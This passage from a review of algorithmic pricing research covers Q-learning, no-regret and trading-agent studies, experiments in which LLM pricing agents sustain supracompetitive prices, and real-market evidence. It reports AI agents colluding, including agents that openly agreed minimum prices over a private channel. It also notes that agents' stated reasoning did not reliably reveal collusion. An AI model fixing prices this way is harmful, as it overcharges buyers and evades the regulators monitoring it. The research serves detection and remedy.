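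Calvano and colleagues also compared each finished rule with the best response to the rival's rule. In 50.5 per cent of sessions, both programs played best responses at the prices they had settled on, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. In the other sessions they came close, and the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2 per cent of profit over all sessions. The rules were rarely best responses in all 225 states, so very few pairs were subgame-perfect.

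All of these tests concern unilateral deviations. Calvano and colleagues came closest to testing joint deviations when they traced the path of prices from every state, including those that arise only if both programs change their prices at once. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from every state. This shows how prices move after a joint deviation, but not whether both programs could profit from one.

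Timo Klein (2021) obtained similar results for Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices. Each program keeps its price for two periods and, on its turn, responds only to the rival's current price. Klein's programs also answered a rival's price cut with lower prices and then slowly returned to high ones, although the outcome depended on how finely the price range was divided. Calvano and colleagues questioned this set-up because software can change prices quickly, and committing to a price for two periods may itself make coordination easier.

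### Collusion or incomplete learning?

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that economists call collusion "genuine" if reward and punishment sustain it, and "spurious" if the pricing programs have merely missed a profitable price cut. The distinction matters for policy because a firm could correct that mistake by installing better software, but such software would not undercut a cartel that punishes price cuts effectively.

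Several studies found high prices where punishment was impossible or unnecessary. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) traced seemingly collusive prices to insufficient exploration. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2024) studied programs that optimize only for current profit. These programs charged high prices because they updated their estimates only for the price they had just charged. When they updated their estimates for every price after each period, prices fell to the competitive level.

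*Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues to an earlier version of that work, attributes the difference to how the programs explore. Some programs try new prices only because their initial estimates are too high, so each price they try earns less than estimated and they move on to the next. According to the reply, programs that explore at random, as in the 2020 experiment, learn genuinely collusive strategies.

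Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel questioned the main evidence for that conclusion. They showed that pairs of rules can produce a pattern in which the rival responds to a deviation by cutting its price, both prices recover and the deviation is unprofitable, without being an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. A proper test would have to cover every unilateral deviation. They ran this test on a market with two prices, where each seller has 16 pure rules, but with 15 prices there are far too many rules to list.

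A standard planning calculation, described earlier, can find the best response to a rival's rule without such a list. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the market of the 2020 experiment and did this calculation for each program. They confirmed that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best response to the rival's rule raised a program's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Both programs were playing best responses in only one pair.

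A test that checks only one-period price cuts can miss a longer series of cuts that is profitable. In the two-seller table from the first section, both sellers earn 10 at high prices and 6 at low prices, and if only one prices low, it earns 14 and its rival 2. Suppose that A always prices high. B prices low for one period after A undercuts it, and prices high after anything else, including a period in which both priced low. If A undercuts once and then returns to the high price, it earns 14, then 2, then 10 in each later period. With δ = 0.95, that is a discounted average of 9.82, less than the 10 it earns by always pricing high. But if A prices low in every period, B alternates between high and low prices, and A earns 14 and 6 in turn, for a discounted average of 10.10.

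These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Calvano and colleagues, who classified 50.5 per cent of sessions as Nash equilibria. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the original check covered only single price changes at the settled prices, after which the program went back to its own rule. But Calvano and colleagues describe a comparison with the best response to the rival's rule, which would also cover longer plans. Differences in training seem to explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent on average, but five pairs are a small sample.

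The return to high prices is weaker evidence of punishment than it first appears. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every starting state, so they would have returned after any disturbance. Programs with random tables also returned to their earlier prices after 70 per cent of forced changes, although they took almost three times as long as trained programs, which returned after 99 per cent. These results do not rule out punishment, because the penance rule also leads back to high prices from every state and is an equilibrium. Checking whether the best unilateral plan is profitable is a better test than examining the shape of the recovery.

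Researchers have also tested how programs respond to forced price increases. Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learning programs start a price war after a rival raises its price, just as they do after a cut, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in 960 of their pairs. Such a response is possible in equilibrium, but human cartels are not known to punish members for charging more. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) tested both a one-period price cut and a price held permanently just above the competitive level, and it also suggests that the programs simply learn to return to their usual prices. Other learning methods can give different results. The neural-network agents in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) lowered their prices after a rival's cut and generally raised them after a rival's increase.

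Faster methods also weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic agents, a newer kind of reinforcement learner that can choose any price in a continuous range. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks at one price per minute. Deviating for one period was unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations and typically gained only a few hundredths of a per cent in the rest. The test did not cover longer deviations, which might gain more.

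In the evidence so far, learning programs often arrive at high prices, and their responses usually make a brief price cut unprofitable. Those responses probably would not stop a competitor that planned ahead, at least for Q-learning. Many pairs of these programs would therefore fail a full test for unilateral deviations, even though their prices are far above the competitive level. Failing the test shows that a better-informed seller could profit by deviating, but buyers still pay the high prices if no such seller appears.

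### Testing programs with a new partner

The programs learn strategies specific to the rival they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new rivals, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. With further learning, the index recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched programs without further learning, and an index based on prices instead of profits fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

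They also matched each program with an artificial rival that priced high until the program undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of programs had undercut the rival and permanently lost the benefit of its high price. An auditor who tested one firm's program against a standard opponent could therefore see competitive prices from a program that charges high prices in its own market, so the test has to include the programs that actually compete with each other.

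### High prices without punishment

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even if neither seller punishes the other and neither can do better by changing its algorithm. In the paper's simplest model, a buyer pays at most 1 and buys from the cheaper of two sellers, which have no costs. If the sellers compete only once, the price falls almost to 0.

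One seller, the learner, uses a "no-regret" algorithm. In the long run, it earns on average at least as much per period as the best fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival charged. The other seller, the optimiser, draws its price from the same probability distribution in every period and never reacts to the learner.

Suppose the optimiser picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A learner that charges p makes a sale whenever the optimiser's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. This is largest at p = 1/2, and a no-regret algorithm must end up charging about that price nearly all the time. The learner then earns 1/4 on average. The optimiser sells only when its price is below 1/2. This happens half the time, at an average price of 1/4, so it earns 1/8 on average. The buyer therefore pays 3/8 on average, far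 more than under competition.

The optimiser can earn more by choosing a better price distribution. If prices are continuous, its best choice is to exceed each price p between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1 with probability 1/(ep). The learner then earns an average of p × 1/(ep) = 1/e at every price in that range. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 slightly more profitable for the learner than the rest, so the learner settles there. The optimiser undercuts it about 63 per cent of the time and also earns 1/e on average, so the buyer pays an average of 2/e (about 0.74). Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found approximately these values numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

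They also considered every unilateral change of algorithm. The learner cannot gain, because the optimiser's price distribution never changes and the learner already charges a best price against it. The optimiser cannot gain noticeably either if the learner has no swap regret, meaning the learner could not have earned more by consistently replacing any of its prices with another. If the optimiser tried to undercut more often, the learner would respond with lower prices. The two algorithms therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium. If a researcher forced the learner to cut its price, the optimiser would not react, so the usual test for punishment would find none.

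No-regret algorithms can also lead to competitive prices. This happens if both sellers have no swap regret, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for a family of common no-regret algorithms. Here, however, the optimiser has a great deal of regret. It earns 0.37 per period, but a fixed price slightly below the learner's price of almost 1 would have won every sale and earned almost 1 per period. Regret audits, which a later section covers, are therefore a possible alternative to looking for punishments.

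Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, agrees that the outcome is not competitive but denies that it is collusion, because collusion requires choices by at least two parties. The learner does only what any good pricing algorithm would do when demand looks stable, so only the optimiser behaves non-competitively. Hartline adds that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that manipulates the market from one that prices naively, and concludes that regulation would have to cover both.

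A coalition test avoids the question of who is responsible, but its result is not very useful either. The outcome is not a strong equilibrium, because if both sellers always charged 1, they would share the sales and each would earn 0.5 instead of 0.37. Competitive pricing is also not a strong equilibrium, and the joint gain from switching to a price of 1 would be almost four times as large.

### Trading agents

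Speculators can collude by trading less on what they know. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) models a market with a new asset in each period, and a few speculators know the asset's value before they trade. "Noise traders" buy or sell random amounts. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset's value and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the speculators' and noise traders' orders only as a combined total, and sets the price to limit both pricing errors and the cost of holding unsold assets.

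The speculators profit from the gap between the asset's value and its price, but their own orders narrow this gap. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth €12 more than its current price, and every 100 shares they order raise the price by €1. The example keeps this price impact fixed, whereas in the model the market maker adjusts to how the speculators trade. Under one-shot competition, each orders 400 shares, the price rises by €8 and each earns €1,600. If they colluded and each ordered only 300, the price would rise by €6 and each would earn €1,800. One of them could then earn €2,025 by ordering 450 while the other still ordered 300. The price reflects two-thirds of the speculators' information under competion but only half under collusion.

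Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if the speculators trade less aggressively than under one-shot competition and earn more as a result, and if a speculator who deviated alone would gain for one period at the others' expense. They replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that observe the asset's current value and its value and price in the previous period. The programs reached collusive profits in two ways, depending on the market.

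Where there is little noise trading and investors who ignore news have a large presence, the programs learn a price trigger. They trade cautiously if the last price moved only moderately with the news, and aggressively if it moved more. In the example, a speculator that orders 450 shares raises the price by €7.50 instead of €6. This deviation is easy to detect if noise traders usually order about 20 shares, which moves the price by only €0.20. If they often order 500, they can move it by €5, and it is hard to infer from the price what the other speculator did. Without enough investors who ignore news, the speculators have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid giving away their information, and deviations are again too hard to infer from prices.

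The programs learn this rule without modelling their rivals. Early in training, aggressive trading looks best because the other programs are still choosing at random. Aggressive trading becomes less profitable once all of them do it. Occasional experiments then show that cautious trading earns more after moderate price moves. As more programs become cautious, moderate moves become more common, which reinforces the pattern.

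Under other conditions, the programs collude through a shared learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. When a program places a large buy order and noise traders happen to buy too, the price jumps and the program loses money. It sharply lowers its estimate of the profit from aggressive trading and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. When noise traders happen to sell, the program makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high, but it keeps trading aggressively and further experience corrects the error. The remaining errors make the programs trade too cautiously, and they all profit because their rivals share the same bias. Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity".

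The two routes respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Effect on price-trigger collusion | Effect on over-pruning collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer speculators | stronger | stronger |
| Less noise trading | stronger | weaker |
| Higher discount factor | stronger | little change |

A test for unilateral deviations should also distinguish price triggers from over-pruning. Under a price trigger, a program that trades more aggressively faces aggressive trading by the others in the next period. Under over-pruning, no such threat restrains the programs, and Dou and colleagues place this outcome outside the concept of Nash equilibrium. Both harm the market in similar ways. More collusion makes prices less informative about the assets' value, increases mispricing and reduces liquidity, so ordinary investors' trades move the price more.

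Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling conduct "collusion" when it involves no agreement, communication or intent. This objection concerns the legal meaning of the term and does not affect the findings that the programs earn more than competing speculators would and that prices become less informative.

In later work by the same researchers, the agents plan ahead instead of only reacting to the market. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how these agents could manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Goldstein (2026) explains that the agents learn to trade aggressively together, creating a bubble, and then unwind their positions together, causing a crash-like reversal. Prices become more volatile and the market more fragile.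 An obvious deviation to test is for one agent to sell before the others, but Goldstein's summary reports only the coordinated price paths.

### What simulations could show about joint deviations

None of these studies calculates whether a group of agents could all gain by deviating together. They test forced price changes by one seller, the best unilateral response to a fixed rule, or unilateral changes of algorithm. The studies that trace prices after both programs move come closest, but they do not compare profits before and after a joint change of rules.

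The previous section showed how to calculate the missing result for two sellers from the profit index. With the demand in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, each seller earns about 0.223 under competition and 0.337 at the monopoly price. Moving to the monopoly price would raise each seller's profit by about 0.017, or 5 per cent, from the average profit index of 0.85, compared with 51 per cent from competition. In a coalition test with a tolerance of 10 per cent, the experiment's average result would pass and competitive pricing would fail.

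The same point holds without any learning in a smaller version of the market. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, reduced the choice to three prices and listed all 101 Nash equilibria that arise as the discount factor varies. The main long-run outcome is the competitive price in 28 of them, a price halfway to monopoly in 48, and the monopoly price in 25. In all but the last 25, the sellers could gain by moving together to another pair of prices, so a test for joint deviations from the main outcome would reject every equilibrium except the most collusive ones.

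With three or more sellers, the profit index is not enough, because a pair might gain by undercutting the others. Calvano and colleagues found that punishments with more sellers were generally longer and harsher than with two, but they tested price cuts by one seller at a time. For three sellers, the linear program described earlier could check whether the pricing programs' responses deter each pair as well as each individual. This would need no new training if the researchers had kept the finished tables.

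Simulation results apply only to the algorithms simulated. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widespread in actual pricing. Q-learning is also unusually easy to examine, because the table it learns gives the price for every state. Language-model agents have no such table, so researchers can only sample their responses to selected situations.

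## Experiments with language-model agents

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text and responds to written instructions, or prompts. Unlike a Q-learning program, it does not have to be trained in the market where it will be used, so a seller can have it set prices immediately.

### Two sellers that use GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) began this line of research with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They placed two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. They chose GPT-4 after a single-seller trial in which it was the only one of five models to find the monopoly price.

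Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, an agent received its production cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and data from up to 100 past periods on both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. Because the model retains nothing between periods, the agent also wrote down plans and insights, which it received again in the next period. The prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but no description of demand, no suggestion to cooperate and no indication that the rival was also a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

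Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. The first told the agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Under the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the profit index was about 0.55. Under the first, prices were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Few people would read either prompt as an invitation to collude. Agents with the first prompt also answered, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so a difference in knowledge does not explain the difference in prices.

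A third prompt described early profit as better than late profit. In theory this should weaken collusion, but the average price hardly changed. The agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as under the second prompt, perhaps because the new wording drew the agents' attention to the future.

The wording of the prompt also affected profits in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should leave such bidders with almost no profit. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits each earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents whose prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often.

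### Fear of price wars

The agents' plans contained 239 sentences about price wars, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 per cent of these came from the prompt that led to higher prices. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning against a price war, erased its insights and had it set a price again.

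Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 0.039, just under a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so the erasure cannot explain the opposite effects. Fear of price wars helps keep prices high, though the effect of a single sentence is modest.

It is less clear that a price cut would start a price war. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other's price was about 0.01 lower in the next period. About half of any change in a seller's own price carried over from one period to the next. If the rival set its prices only by these two patterns, it would eventually match only a fifth of a permanent cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and earn 0.327 per period. A seller that permanently cut its price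 to 1.60 would earn 0.347 per period, even after its rival dropped to 1.76.

So the average response looks too weak to deter a lasting price cut. Agents may respond more strongly to large cuts than this average suggests, but Fish and colleagues did not test this by forcing any cuts. Their evidence that agents expect punishment is stronger than their evidence that agents would carry it out. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, also found with nine models that reading agents' stated reasoning did not reliably reveal collusion.

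### Mixing different agents

Both sellers in these experiments usually had the same model and prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents' patience, data and size, and the number of sellers. They used a smaller open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with ten runs per condition. They told "patient" agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and "impatient" agents to care only about current profit.

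| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without data on its rival's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

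Differences in patience and data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. When the models differed in size, the larger one tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. Two impatient agents charged the competitive price.

The data result fits the theory of punishment. If the rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the δ that permanent reversion requires in the two-seller table rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + ρ). The required δ is 2/3 when the rival misses half of all cuts, and no δ below 1 is enough when the rival misses all of them.

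For three, four and five sellers, Keppo and colleagues report smaller rises of 36, 11 and 3 per cent. These percentages are all measured from the competitive price for two sellers, but with the same demand, the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table therefore uses the lower competitive price for each number of sellers. Three agents reached the monopoly price of 2.00, and even five stayed well above their competitive price, although they never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods. Adding sellers therefore weakened collusion less than the published percentages suggest.

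In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) mixed models from four companies. In each market, four sellers competed for 200 periods. The sellers used the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each company's settings allowed. Lee tested each model on its own, each pair of models with two sellers per model, and all four models together, running each combination 20 times. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

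| Market | Average profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price, and lowered their prices over the first 30 periods or so. Then they and the Claude agents almost stopped changing their prices, so the market tended to stay at the level it had reached. Having two Gemini sellers raised that level. With GPT in the market, prices rarely settled. With only 20 runs per combination, most differences between mixed and single-model markets could be due to chance after accounting for the number of comparisons. The best-supported effect of mixing is the low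 profits in the market with one agent from each model.

In mixed markets, sellers that kept prices higher earned less than those that undercut them. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. The DeepSeek sellers earned more in 14 of the 20 runs and less in only one. Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave two competing GPT-4 agents different prompts. The agent with the more aggressive prompt charged less and earned more, but both priced above the competitive level.

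### Which groups could gain by deviating together

Lee did not test joint deviations, but the demand function can be used to calculate what each group of sellers could gain in a single period. Suppose all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and earn 0.201 each. A group then switches to the common price that is best for its members, while the others keep charging 2.05.

| Size of group | Best common price | Profit per member | Profit of each outsider |
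|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.355 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.253 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 0.214 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.201 | – |

Every group smaller than the whole market gains at first from deviating, and a lone seller gains most because it can take customers from three rivals. If a cartel's responses deter a lone seller, a pair may therefore be less tempted to deviate, but only two members remain to punish the pair.

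The same calculation for the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers shows that the Gemini pair, which charges higher prices, has more to gain from a joint price cut. At their average prices, each Gemini seller would earn 0.167 and each DeepSeek seller 0.197. If the Gemini sellers cut their prices together to 1.63, each would earn 0.192, or 15 per cent more. The DeepSeek sellers could gain only 5 per cent, by cutting theirs together to 1.66.

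Neither gain would last if the other pair followed, because all four would then earn less than 0.16. Lee's data suggest that the other pair would respond slowly. In settled markets, DeepSeek sellers lowered their price in the next period after 31 per cent of new undercuts, and Gemini sellers after 22 per cent. But these figures include undercuts of a single cent, and sellers might respond more often to a larger cut by two rivals at once. A researcher could settle the question by forcing down the prices of two sellers and watching the other pair for many periods.

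Only all four sellers together could gain without risking any response. If all four raised their prices to 2.05, the Gemini sellers would gain 20 per cent and the DeepSeek sellers 2 per cent. A test for joint deviations would therefore reject this market for the same reason it rejects competitive pricing.

In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, prices overshot and stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned just 0.034, less than half of the competitive profit. A single seller could have earned 0.543 for at least one period by cutting its price to 1.79, and all four could have earned 0.201 each by cutting their prices to 2.05 together. This profitable joint deviation would also benefit buyers, since it lowers prices. The profit index in these runs is about −0.4, which an auditor who looked only at profits could mistake for intense competition.

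### Open agreement and silent price matching

None of these agents could talk to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game run with and without a private channel between agents. Three to eight agents had the same wholesale costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With the private channel, they began to coordinate almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

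That is open price-fixing, and it is much easier to recognise than the high prices in the other experiments because the agents wrote the agreement down. The communication channel also makes joint deviations more practical, because a group can agree on new prices at once instead of finding them by trial and error.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication and found that the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. It calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Competing sellers with the same goods and costs would also match prices, but at close to cost, and Anthropic gives neither the prices nor a competitive benchmark. Another possible explanation is that agents built on the same model often make the same choice independently, as Anthropic observes. In one run of a programming exercise, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate work the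 same name. Such similarity does not always lead to cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all defected at the same time and reduced their own rewards.

### Warnings and penalties

Wording in a prompt might lower prices if other wording can raise them. Garra (2026) tested this in September in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the prompts and two-seller market of Fish and colleagues, with seven runs per condition. The study's index compares prices, not profits, with the competitive and monopoly levels.

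| Condition | Index, prompt with higher prices | Index, prompt that mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning about a regulator | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning told agents that a regulator monitored the market and might penalise sustained high prices. It helped, but six of the seven runs with the first prompt still ended above the competitive price. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) studied a different market, in which two sellers chose quantities, and found that telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

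Under Garra's penalty, the agents see their actual profit minus φ × X and are not told about the deduction. X is a running total of past overcharges. The overcharge in a period is the amount by which the price exceeds the competitive price, times the quantity sold. Each period, X shrinks by 10 per cent and then grows by 15 per cent of the new overcharge. The factor φ represents the probability of detection. It starts at 2 per cent and rises when the price index has averaged more than 0.2 over the last 25 periods, or when prices have just gone up.

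When prices return to the competitive level, new overcharges stop and the penalty fades. The running total halves in about seven periods and falls to 7 per cent of its starting value after 25. In the last 50 periods, sellers with the first prompt charged 2.5 per cent more than the competitive price on average and lost 4.7 per cent of their profit to the penalty. The penalty grows again only if prices rise, so the regulator has to keep monitoring prices.

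The formula also shows how the penalty affects the sellers' joint incentives. The figures below assume that both sellers charge the same price long enough for the penalty to level off.

| Price of both sellers | Profit of each | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 1.650 | 0.289 | 0.021 | 0.269 |
| 1.730 | 0.312 | 0.052 | 0.260 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.163 | 0.174 |

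The penalty leaves sellers worse off at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, but they still gain from a moderate joint increase. Moving together from the competitive price to about 1.65, the best price for the pair, would earn each seller around 0.046 more, compared with 0.115 from moving to the monopoly price without a penalty. Competitive pricing is therefore still not a strong Nash equilibrium. The agents ended up below 1.65 on average, at 1.51 with the first prompt, so they did not find the best joint price within 300 periods, though more capable or more patient agents might.

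The third seller lowered prices most, even though it only picked random prices close to the competitive price for two sellers. The index for this condition already accounts for the stronger competition a third seller brings. Adding a third seller as a remedy would require a real new competitor with goods to sell. Garra regards all these results as exploratory because they come from few runs of a single model.

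### Time horizons, known demand and newer models

A run of 300 periods covers ten months if sellers change prices daily, but only five hours if they change them every minute. Lee found in a trial that extending a run from 200 to 300 periods changed little. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, so they would have missed any later breakdown.

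The researchers also knew the exact demand and costs, so they could calculate how far prices were from competitive levels. The agents had to learn about demand from their own sales, but demand usually stayed the same throughout a run. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when demand varied at random or one seller had a better product. They did not test the effects of new competitors, changing costs or other complications of real markets.

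The models change quickly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. With the first prompt, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit index was about 0.43. Two sellers who both steadily charged 1.79 would have an index of about 0.9, so the results must have differed greatly between runs, periods or sellers. Garra's DeepSeek agents charged less than the original GPT-4 agents under both prompts, and with the second prompt their average price was below the competitive level.

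Several generations of models from different companies have set prices above the competitive level, but how far prices rise depends on the model, the prompt and the rivals. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to change. A seller that switches models or rewords its prompt in effect has a new pricing agent, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

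## Evidence from real markets and court cases

In real markets, researchers can observe prices and sometimes sales but, unlike in simulations and experiments, rarely costs or the pricing software. The main field evidence comes from studies of German petrol stations and American rental housing, and from lawsuits over software for landlords and casino hotels.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database in real time. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. Most of these changes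 occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | none |
| Two stations, one adopts | none |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

The figures for two stations come from a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues. A 28 per cent rise would take a station's margin over the wholesale price from, for example, 8 cents per litre to about 10 cents.

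Software that only predicted demand better should also help a station without competitors. Such stations showed no gain, which suggests that the software weakened competition instead. In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one might expect if the programs had to learn to avoid price cuts. But a station that changes its price ten times a day makes only 3,650 changes in a year, far fewer than the 850,000 periods that the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues needed on average. The stations' programs may have learned from past data, or their operators may have changed the settings.

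The stations also chose whether to adopt the software, and if those that expected weaker competition were more likely to adopt it, their margins might have risen anyway. To reduce this bias, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from decisions at its brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions in a single town. This works only if those decisions affect a station's margin solely through the software. If a brand introduced software and negotiated cheaper fuel at the same time, the software's estimated effect would include the effect of the cheaper fuel. Assad and colleagues could also have misclassified a station as an adopter if its manager began changing prices more often by hand.

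Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, suggest in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that competing stations may instead coordinate through a shared software supplier, an arrangement lawyers call "hub and spoke". Assad and colleagues could not observe the software, so they could not tell whether separate programs had learned to keep prices high or one supplier had coordinated them.

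### Rental housing in the United States

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) had better information on adoption. It combines records of which management companies used pricing software with rents and occupancy in individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software charged lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries, as one would expect if the software responded better to demand. An earlier version of the paper also reports that, during recoveries, markets with more users of the software had higher average rents and lower occupancy.

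Calder-Wang and Kim used a conduct test to distinguish better pricing from coordination. Suppose a flat rents for $1,500 a month, and a model of demand implies a markup of $313 if each landlord maximises its own profit. The landlord's cost would then be $1,187. If all users of the same software maximise their joint profit, the markup might be $338 and the cost $1,162. The researcher cannot observe the cost, but can check which set of implied costs behaves more like real costs. For example, a building's costs should not change just because its neighbours adopt the same software.

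The test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same software. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, this raised markups on 4.2 million flats by an average of $25 per month, or about $1.3 billion a year in total. The test compares only two models at a time, so the favoured model may still be wrong.

The conduct test is the closest field research has come to a coalition test. If the users of a program maximise their joint profit given everyone else's rents, they cannot all gain by deviating together. Calder-Wang and Kim treat this as evidence of coordination, but it would count as a pass in a test for strong equilibria.

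The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated the cost of coordination at about $70 per month for each flat priced by an algorithm. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows that this estimate is based partly on two demand elasticities from Calder-Wang and Kim. A building loses 4.79 per cent of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1 per cent, but only 1.93 per cent if all buildings do so together. The Council interpolated between these figures according to the share of flats that used the software.

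If a quarter of the flats in a market use the software, the interpolated elasticity is 0.75 × 4.79 + 0.25 × 1.93, or about 4.08. Under the standard rule for a profit-maximising price, rent equals cost × e/(e − 1), where e is the elasticity. Rent rises from 1.26 to 1.33 times the cost, or by about 5 per cent, which is roughly $70 on a rent of $1,500. This calculation assumes that landlords who use the software coordinate, so it estimates how much coordination would raise rents, not whether landlords coordinate. The Council acknowledges that real elasticities would change with the level of rents.

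A PYMNTS article uses work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to explain why the $25 estimate is so small. When most buildings are nearly full, a landlord that raises its rent loses few tenants because rivals have little room for them. Landlords then have less to gain from raising rents together. A landlord may also leave a flat empty in the hope of letting it later at a higher rent, so empty flats and rising rents do not prove coordination.

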